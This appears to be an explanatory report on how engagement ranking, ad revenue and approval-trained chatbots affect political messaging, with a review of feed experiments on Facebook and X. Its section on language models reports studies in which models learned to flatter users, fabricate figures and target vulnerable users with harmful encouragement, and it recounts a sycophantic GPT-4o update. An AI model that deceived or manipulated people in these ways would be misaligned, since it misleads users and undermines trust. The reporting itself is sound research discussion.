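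In the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart, compared with the previous six months. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material did best. His example was a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. His staff, he wrote, felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a commercial interest in getting Facebook's ranking change reversed, but the company's data scientists took his complaint seriously and wrote in a memo that its approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news". Other internal memos found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually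 common among reshares.

### What European parties told Facebook

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers wrote up what political parties in Europe had told the company. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and it attributed this to Facebook's new algorithm. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The researchers wrote that these parties claimed to try to avoid such attacks, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". Some parties said they had shifted their policy positions towards ones that did better on Facebook. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

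A *Washington Post* report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) describes an April 2019 document from a research trip to the European Union. European politicians told the team that the 2018 algorithm change had altered politics "for the worse", and Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online. Gizmodo's directory of the leaked papers lists a document titled "Political Party Response to '18 Algorithmic Change".

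The documents are good evidence that parties made these claims and that Facebook's employees knew about them by the spring of 2019. The claims themselves rest on the parties' own accounts. The 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own output, and the documents don't name the party. Politicians who have started insulting opponents may want to blame an algorithm, and parties that want more reach have a reason to complain about the ranking. But it is embarrassing for a party to admit that it changed its policies to do better in the feed, and parties in several countries gave similar accounts.

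American Republicans had a different complaint. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told Hagey and Horwitz that "healthy" was a cover for limiting the spread of conservative and Trump videos. He had noticed political videos doing worse from mid-2017, months before the announcement. His account and the European ones agree only that campaigns watched their reach closely and looked to the ranking to explain changes in it.

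In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. In the spring of 2020 Facebook reduced the weight of downstream MSI for civic and health information, after this had helped limit false content in early tests. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented Zuckerberg with a plan to extend the change to other subjects. According to her memo, he was open to testing it but would not launch it if it meant "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 the company announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content.

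Facebook, now Meta, rejected the wider charge. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said its spokesman Andy Stone, who pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team working on the problem. Stone is probably right about the origin of partisan division, but the Polish party made a much narrower claim about what one team had posted before and after a known date.

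### Looking for the change in the data

A researcher could test such a claim by measuring how the share of negative messages changed from 2017 to 2018 in the Polish party's Facebook posts and in its press releases, which no feed ranks. If the share rose from 50% to 80% on Facebook and from 50% to 60% in the press releases, the general mood of Polish politics might explain ten percentage points of the Facebook increase and Facebook the other twenty. The comparison could still understate Facebook's effect, because a press officer who has learned to attack on Facebook may write angrier press releases too.

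Most evidence on how ranking changes affect what people publish lacks either a before-and-after comparison or a control group. In Spain, for example, the consultancy Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and society rose by 43% over fifteen months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, which would have made Spaniards angrier under any algorithm.

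A study of local party pages in the United States concluded that changes at Facebook may have doubled the shares of local Republican parties' posts relative to Democratic ones in the first half of 2019, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. The Democratic parties posted more often during that time, so the number of posts does not show that parties changed how much they published in response to the shift in shares. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not tell what had caused the shift, which they dated to late 2018, without access to the algorithm.

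Germano and colleagues do have a before and after and a comparison group, but they measure opinions. In Italy they used Ipsos surveys from June 2017 to June 2018. The surveys didn't ask about Facebook, so they compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who did not. Before the change, 36% of all respondents placed themselves outside the moderate centre. After it, that share rose by 4.6 percentage points more among the internet users than among the others. Dislike of opposing parties also rose more among internet users, by about 0.12 standard deviations. (The article's text gives 0.9, which doesn't fit the figures in its own table.)

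In Pew Research Center surveys in the United States from 2016 to 2019, the share of people calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose more among Facebook users than among users of other social media. The difference was about seven percentage points in the versions of the analysis with the strictest controls and four or five in the others, though one of those smaller estimates was not statistically significant by the usual standards.

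A comparison of this kind can detect effects that an experiment on a few thousand users would miss, because the ranking changed for everyone at once and publishers had reason to respond. But the results may also reflect anything else that reached internet users at the same time. The Italian effect became statistically significant from the third month after the update, shortly after the general election of March 2018. The estimates grew when Germano and colleagues left out January to March, so the campaign is unlikely to be the cause, but the data still include the upheaval that followed the election. If Facebook's change did make Italians more extreme, the surveys don't show whether it altered what people wrote or reordered what they would have written anyway.

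The strongest evidence against a general shift towards negative posts comes from news organisations. In *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) examined 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 media organisations in six countries, including Poland and Spain, from January 2020 to April 2024. Negative posts were rarer than the others and drew less engagement, so an editor guided by engagement would have had no reason to publish more bad news.

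These results are compatible with the parties' accounts, but they make it harder to extend those accounts to the press. The Spanish parties described attacks on opponents, and a news report can be negative without attacking anyone, as a report of a flood is. The data also start two years after the ranking change and cover the period when Facebook was reducing the weight of comments and shares on political posts.

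### How individuals learn from likes

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), the psychologist William Brady and colleagues examined whether the reactions ordinary users get to their posts change what they write. They trained software to recognise moral outrage in tweets and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Users tended to express more outrage the day after their outraged posts got more likes and retweets than usual.

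The effect was small. If the feedback on someone's outrage doubled, the model predicted 2–3% more outrage the next day, so a person who expressed outrage in 20 of every 100 tweets would express it in about 20.5. These small increases might add up over years, or people might return to their usual tone once they stopped getting the likes. The study's daily figures don't show which is right.

In observational data, a two-day scandal could have caused both the likes a user received on Monday and the anger they expressed on Tuesday. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments in which a total of 240 people chose between outraged and neutral posts on a simulated Twitter. Participants who received more likes for outrage learned to choose it more often. In the real Twitter data, users in ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage overall but responded less to feedback, perhaps because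 they already knew what their followers liked.

People learn from an audience which remarks go over well, even in a village hall. A ranked feed distorts that feedback by changing how many people see each post. Suppose an author publishes a joke and an angry post, and 3% of the people who see each one like it. If a chronological feed shows each post to 1,000 people, both get 30 likes. If a ranked feed shows the angry post to 3,000 people instead, it gets 90, and the author may conclude that readers like her anger three times as much as her jokes.

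### Advertising on misleading sites

Likes and reach are worth money to anyone who sells advertising, including websites with no staff and no reputation to protect. Much of the advertising on the web reaches such sites automatically. A site's owner installs code from an advertising company, and each time a page loads, software auctions the ad space. The bids depend largely on the visitor. A bicycle maker, for example, may want to reach people who have recently looked at bicycles. If one of them opens a page that falsely reports a cancelled election, the bicycle ad may appear there even though nobody at the company chose the page, and the site's owner gets a share of the payment.

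In *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (*Nature*, 2024), Ahmad, Sen and colleagues measured how common advertising is on sites that publish misinformation. They combined lists of these sites with records of more than nine million ad appearances by over 40,000 advertisers from 2019 to 2021. About three-quarters of the sites carried advertising. Companies that used automated ad platforms were about ten times as likely to have their ads appear on these sites as companies that did not.

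That ratio doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because companies that use ad platforms usually advertise on many more sites of every kind. A survey of decision-makers gives clearer evidence that the placements are unintended. Most of those whose companies' ads had appeared on misinformation sites didn't know it, and they strongly preferred to avoid such sites. In a separate experiment, some consumers turned away from a company when they learned where its ads had run, so companies also have a commercial reason to avoid these sites.

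The study shows that advertising pays for much of this material, but not how much of it would disappear without advertising. A site that exists to promote a cause might find donors, while one that exists to earn money would have to find another subject.

### Political content made for revenue

The best-known sites of the second kind came from Veles, a town of about 45,000 people in what is now North Macedonia. In November 2016 Craig Silverman and Lawrence Alexander of BuzzFeed News found that people there were running at least 140 websites about American politics, most of them pro-Trump. The young men the reporters interviewed said they didn't care about Trump. They had tried other political material, including posts for Bernie Sanders supporters, and found that nothing spread on Facebook as well as stories for Trump supporters. Readers who clicked through saw automated ads, and American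 visitors earned the sites several times as much as visitors from elsewhere.

Later reporting by BuzzFeed News and its partners found that the business was more political in origin than accounts of apolitical teenagers had suggested. A Macedonian lawyer who helped start it had worked with American conservatives. The imitators still seem to have been motivated by money. They knowingly published false stories, but helping a candidate was a by-product of seeking the most clicks.

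Writing for such sites took time even when the writers copied most of it. Generative AI has since cut production costs. If a video earns $2 per thousand views, it needs 25,000 views to break even when it costs $50 to make, but only 500 when it costs $1. At the lower cost, a producer can post hundreds of videos on every subject that might catch on, then make more about the subjects that do.

In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that more than 150 anonymous YouTube channels had used cheap AI tools to produce false stories about Keir Starmer's Labour government. The non-profit group Reset Tech, which identified the channels, said their videos had about 1.2 billion views that year. The researchers thought the channels belonged to opportunists seeking advertising money and found no sign of a political sponsor. YouTube took the channels down. View counts don't show how many people watched for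 more than a few seconds or believed what they heard, but views made the channels worth running.

Platforms also pay creators directly, so they can earn money without a website. X shares revenue with users whose posts attract enough engagement from paying subscribers. In March 2026, as fabricated footage of the war with Iran spread on X, Nikita Bier, then its head of product, announced that anyone who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without labelling them would lose that income for 90 days.

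## Language models trained to sell, engage or please

The people behind the YouTube channels about Starmer's government used AI to make videos cheaply, but someone still had to check the view counts and decide what to make next. A company can automate that step too by training a language model (software that generates text) on its audience's reactions.

### When the system writes the message

Feeds and ad auctions choose among existing messages. A language model writes a message word by word, using probabilities for each possible next word that change during training. The training objective can therefore affect the wording itself.

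Suppose a bus company raises its fares by 10%, and a local news site asks a model for ten posts about it. Nine give the correct figure, but the tenth gives 50% and gets the most clicks. A feed would show the tenth post to more people. If the site trains its model on the most-clicked posts, the model also becomes more likely to exaggerate in its next story, about hospital waiting lists. This can happen even if the editor never wanted a false figure and told the model to stick to the facts.

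A model can also write something different for each reader, which makes its output harder to audit. Researchers could audit X by collecting posts that many people saw, but a chatbot's answer usually has only one reader.

### Training on what an audience prefers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to sell products, win votes and collect likes. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, about competition that leads everyone to give up things they value. The researchers used two models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Both are small by current standards, with about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

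1. The model receives a source text: an Amazon description of an electronic product, the biography of a candidate for the US Congress, or a news article from CNN or the *Daily Mail*. Its instructions ask for a sales pitch, a campaign speech or a post that will get the most likes, and tell it to stay faithful to the source.
2. It writes two versions.
3. GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, plays 20 different people, each of whom chooses one version. The example personas in the paper are film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
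4. The researchers discard the losing version and fine-tune the model on the winner, which means training it further so that it becomes more likely to write such text.
5. The trained and original models each write about 1,024 new source texts, and the personas choose between their messages.
6. A larger model, GPT-4o, checks the messages for several kinds of harm.

Training on the winners alone is called rejection fine-tuning. El and Zou also tried a method they call text feedback, in which the model learns to predict what each persona said about the two versions. Training then reduces

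loss = −log P(winning message) − sum over 20 personas of log P(persona's comment),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a text. The formula has no term for truth, so only the instructions and the model's earlier training discourage it from making things up. One training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor, which almost any business could afford.

The trained models won between 50% and 57.5% of their contests with the originals. GPT-4o flagged the following percentages of messages.

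| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsafe encouragement in social posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
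| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in social posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Most rates went up, but usually by no more than two percentage points. The largest relative increase, 188.6%, was in Qwen's social posts, where disinformation rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. In Llama's posts it fell from about 80 to 57, although the personas liked both models' posts more after training. Qwen's rate was still lower than Llama's after training.

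### The abstract and the tables

According to the paper's abstract, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. In both cases, the gain and the harm come from different training runs. Only the social media figures come from a single run. The figures matched by training run are as follows.

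| Training run | Wins above 50%, in points | Relative change in flagged messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | misrepresentation +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 5.9 | misrepresentation +14.0% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 4.9 | disinformation +26.2%, populism +8.5% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 | disinformation +22.3%, populism +12.5% |
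| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 | disinformation +188.6%, unsafe encouragement +16.3% |

Matching the runs changes the size of the trade-off but not its direction. In the elections task, disinformation looks slightly worse than the abstract suggests. "Increase in sales" is more misleading, because every persona had to buy one of two products, so total sales could not rise. The 14.0% increase in misrepresentation means that about three more pitches in a thousand contained misrepresentation.

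The labels also cover less than their names suggest. GPT-4o checked for disinformation by looking for numbers that were not in the source text, so it would miss a false accusation that contained no number and would flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model's post gave 80. That is an error, but far from what most people mean by disinformation. The populism check looked for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", and it flagged about a quarter of the speeches before any training.

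El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 20 messages for each kind of harm, and the two mostly agreed. But GPT-4o had flagged half of those messages, whereas in several of the tasks it flagged only 1–2% of messages. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, these errors could make up half of the flagged messages in those tasks, and a sample of ten harmless messages would probably not reveal the problem.

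### From film characters to real audiences

The researchers repeated the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The trained models again won more often than not. Populism rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by 18%, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Disinformation in social posts fell in three of the four runs and rose by 77% in the other, Qwen with text feedback. That was also the only combination of model and method that produced a sharp rise with the first audience.

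For the sales task, 38 people compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% among simulated shoppers. The result is less certain than the statistical test implies, because the test treats the 925 choices as independent although they concern only 49 pairs of descriptions. The similar percentages suggest that simulated shoppers can stand in for real ones in judging which pitch is more appealing. They don't show that people prefer the false claims, or that real voters and news readers would behave like simulated ones. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise a fabrication.

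The cause of the extra harm is also uncertain. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing might weaken its earlier training, whatever the audience prefers. A control model fine-tuned on randomly picked versions would separate that effect from that of competition, but the paper compares the trained models only with the originals and each other.

Two of the three tasks, sales and social media, have a commercial objective. A campaign that trains a model to win votes is pursuing a political goal, so the populist speeches are not a side effect of seeking profit. The sales task concerned electronics rather than politics. The social media task comes closest to showing an unintended political effect, since a publisher that wants likes may get inaccurate news posts as a by-product, but inaccuracy changed in opposite directions in the two models.

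When the researchers tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company's software rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks. That safeguard depends on the stated subject of the training, so a publisher who trained a model on general news to get more likes could pass it even if many of the articles were about politics. It also doesn't apply to Qwen or Llama, which people can train without OpenAI's service.

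### Models trained on users' approval

Companies that run chatbots get audience reactions from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. These ratings are free, unlike those of paid reviewers, and satisfied users are more likely to come back. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model might learn from such ratings.

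The researchers started with a version of Llama 3 8B that Meta had trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then used the updated model in the next round. The conversations covered therapy, bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

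In the political conversations, users revealed their opinions through the wording of their questions. One user might ask why rent control always ruins cities, and another why politicians refuse to protect tenants with it. The model learned to agree strongly with the user's opinion, however extreme. It had often agreed with users before the training, which increased this tendency.

This differs from the pressure in El and Zou's experiment, where a message had to please most of the 20 personas. A chatbot trained on individual ratings can praise rent control to one user and condemn it to another. This need not help either party, but it might make people on both sides more certain of their views, which Williams and colleagues did not test. Each of their political conversations was a single question and answer, so the model was rewarded for matching a user's existing opinion, not for changing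 it. They also tried planning over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and produced little more harm than planning over one or two.

Their best-known result comes from the therapy conversations. Only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognise those users and give it to them while treating the rest properly. Averages hide such behaviour, because if a model gave harmful answers to nine in ten of these users and to nobody else, only 1.8% of its answers overall would be harmful. A model could similarly learn to endorse conspiracy theories only to people who already believe them, but the researchers did not run the political task with a small minority of such users.

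The researchers mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, but this did little to reduce harm in the therapy task, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the data. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the data. This helped in some cases, but in the political and therapy tasks the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that got through. Even the most harmful models often showed no change on standard tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

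These results came from simulated users, all of whom rewarded agreement in the political task, whereas real people sometimes appreciate a correction. Williams and colleagues reply that the problem can arise even if only a small minority of users reward bad answers, and their therapy result supports this. Similar behaviour emerged when they trained Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

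### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, something similar happened in ChatGPT, OpenAI's public chatbot. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the chatbot's main model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Two days after the rollout, the company changed the model's instructions, and it then restored the previous version.

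OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each signal determines how the model behaves, much as ranking weights determine what a feed shows. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

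A small change in weights can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose a man whose planning application has failed tells a chatbot that the whole council is corrupt. On a scale from 0 to 10, a careful answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on predicted approval, while an answer that agrees with him scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the careful answer scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 60%, the agreeable answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

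OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests track ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so a model trained partly to earn good ratings should do well in them. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first statement, which admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

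OpenAI's update provides better evidence than a simulation does that training on approval can change what a widely used assistant tells people, and that ordinary product tests can miss the change. The role of the thumbs ratings in particular is less certain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's account doesn't mention politics. A model that validates anger will presumably do so when someone is angry about immigration or taxes, but the company published no figures on such conversations, and the update was live for only a few days.

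OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to block releases over such problems. Standard tests picked up little in Williams and colleagues' experiment, so the value of that promise depends on which tests the company uses and which kinds of users those tests imitate.

### Advertising in chatbots

When OpenAI withdrew that update, ChatGPT carried no advertising. The company began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below answers on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. It puts ChatGPT's audience at over 1.2 billion people a week. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Cuts Off Rivals' Ads on ChatGPT* reports that the company is aiming for $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030.

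Other companies also combine AI answers with advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compiled their official positions as of May 2026. Google used its existing auctions to place ads around the AI summaries at the top of its search results, and in some countries within them. Microsoft showed ads in Copilot, separately from the assistant's answers. For Meta AI, the paper lists a shopping mode and ad personalisation across Meta's apps.

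OpenAI excludes **political ads** from ChatGPT for now. Its *Ad policies* (version of 20 November 2026) bans ads for or against candidates, parties, public policies and positions on contested social issues. The ban covers encouragement to vote, so even the neutral ads that Ali and colleagues ran on Facebook would break it. Government bodies cannot advertise either, and OpenAI does not place ads in conversations about political campaigning or persuasion. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* separately forbids using its models to produce campaign messages at scale.

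These rules remove the most direct way for ad money to influence politics, but they may not last. In *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, Southern (2026) counted four changes to the company's ad rules between March and August, and OpenAI now allows some health and finance ads. The published rules are also sometimes incomplete. In September, OpenAI told some partners that it would no longer accept ads for image and audio tools that compete with its own, but PYMNTS noted that the public policy did not include this change.

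ChatGPT chooses ads using the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, can also use past chats and stored information about the user. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that users can switch personalisation off, and that personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. OpenAI promises that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and never learn what political topics someone has discussed. That promise does not rule out an old conversation about politics affecting which ad the system picks.

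OpenAI chooses among ads by relevance, expected outcome and the advertiser's bid, as Meta does. Commercial ads could therefore reach politically different audiences without any advertiser intending it. For example, if OpenAI's rules allowed a newspaper to advertise a subscription offer, the system might learn to show the ad mainly to people who share the paper's outlook.

**Influence on answers.** OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and cannot change what it writes. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that users cannot check this without access to the training data and methods. Experiments show that a company could easily make a model favor sponsors with only an instruction and no extra training. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which the operator's instructions gently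 encouraged a sponsored flight, and most of 23 models recommended it at about twice the price. A short request from the user for a table could prevent this, but users may not know to ask. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites research in which people missed sponsored recommendations inside chatbot answers even when a label disclosed them.

Ads can also affect answers indirectly. A chatbot, like a feed, can show more ads if people use it more, so a company has a reason to prefer a model people enjoy talking to. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent, but it looks at patterns of use when it tests new models. Such tests can favour longer conversations even if nobody intends it, as they can with feeds.

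Outside researchers have begun to study the ads on ChatGPT. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees them. To find out whether commercial training changes users' politics, a company could extend the kind of test that OpenAI ran before the April 2025 update. It could randomly assign users to either a model trained partly on approval or the same model trained without that reward. After several months of ordinary use, it could ask both groups how they feel about the political parties and how sure they are of their opinions.

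## Experiments on political attitudes

Researchers have run experiments on how feeds and political ads affect political attitudes. They take a sample of a platform's users, change what a randomly chosen group of them sees, and survey the whole sample some weeks later. Because the group is chosen at random, it should be like the rest of the sample in other respects.

Each estimate comes with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If ratings of the opposing party rise by 2 points and the interval runs from 0.1 to 3.9, the real effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. When the interval includes zero, researchers report no detectable effect, but the real effect could still be any value inside the interval.

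### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra et al., 2023) reports an experiment that moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to chronological ones. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform, and the experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the US presidential election.

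The experiment was part of a joint project between academics and Meta. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor findings.

People given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and were less active there. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

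The researchers had expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization over issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. They found no detectable change in users' issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

The experiment was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations. By one estimate, affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the experiment would probably have detected a shift equal to about eighteen months of that growth.

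The null result reflects the combined effect of all the changes, though. People on the chronological feed saw fewer insults but more untrustworthy posts, and these two changes could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions.

Another experiment in the project, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), made a narrower change by cutting posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of its 23,377 participants. Those users then saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes that the researchers had chosen in advance, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. If echo chambers on Facebook were a strong and quickly reversible cause of polarization, this experiment should have found some sign of it.

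### Facebook's emergency measures

Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's ranking, which changed during the study. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in a letter, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, that the original article had not reported these measures. According to Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, *Science*, which had published the experiment, ran the letter on 26 September 2024.

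Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of how often users viewed links to news articles. From election day to early March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of this gap.

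Roughly, if the chronological feed contains 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed contains about 59, and undoing a 24% cut would raise that number to about 78. By this estimate, Facebook's ordinary ranking would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but only 22% less instead of 41%.

The calculation assumes that the measures were in force for the whole experiment and affected only the ranked feed. It also mixes two definitions of "untrustworthy", because Guess and colleagues used reports against the posting accounts, while Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their estimate.

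Guess and colleagues had already said in their original article that a different ranking system might have produced different results. In a newspaper report on the later dispute, excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about what it was doing. Both Meta and its research partners said that Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions. The editor of *Science* thought no correction was warranted, but he said that with another election approaching, "we care about people citing this paper".

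The experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's ranking, so its null result doesn't establish how the ordinary version affects attitudes. The criticism is not evidence that the ordinary version changes them, either.

Outsiders still don't know when most of the 63 measures began or exactly what each one did. Researchers can register their plans in advance, as Guess and colleagues did, but platforms don't announce when they will change the ranking, which is a problem for every experiment that uses a live feed.

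### Switching X's ranking on and off

Guess and colleagues removed ranking from users' feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both removing ranking and adding it. In 2023 X let users choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help.

The researchers recruited active American users of X through the polling firm YouGov and asked which feed they were using. About 76% used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it. In the summer of 2023, 4,965 participants completed the final survey after an average of seven weeks. About 85% of them said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

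This design produced four groups. The table gives average outcomes for each, in per cent.

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
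| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |

Turning on the ranking raised agreement with Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points (interval 0.7 to 8.7). Each person's score moves in steps of a third, so the average change is equivalent to about one person in seven replacing one priority with a more Republican one.

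The share of people who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2). Negative sentiment towards the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). The intervals are wide because only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed, so the true effects could be much smaller than the estimates.

Researchers who test many outcomes will find some changes by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21) in a conservative direction, which would be unlikely if the ranking had no effect.

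On average, people who switched to the ranked feed came to worry about different issues and to see some current events differently. Partisanship and affective polarization (dislike of the other side) did not change detectably in either direction.

Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of the political outcomes. After the switch to the chronological feed, the combined index changed by only 0.017 standard deviations, and the published p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal as large as the original shift. This interval is better evidence that the two switches differ than the significance tests alone, since one estimate can narrowly pass a test and another narrowly fail it.

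The effect seemed to come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. Gauthier and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the groups were small.

### Why views did not change back

To see what the ranking added, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each person's ranked and chronological feeds. A language model then classified the posts and the accounts that posted them.

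| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Ranking raised the share of conservative posts more than the share of liberal ones, which fits the earlier audits of amplification. Liberal posts were still roughly twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, probably because the participants included many more Democrats than Republicans. The largest political change was in whose posts appeared, with news organisations losing more than half of their share and activists gaining.

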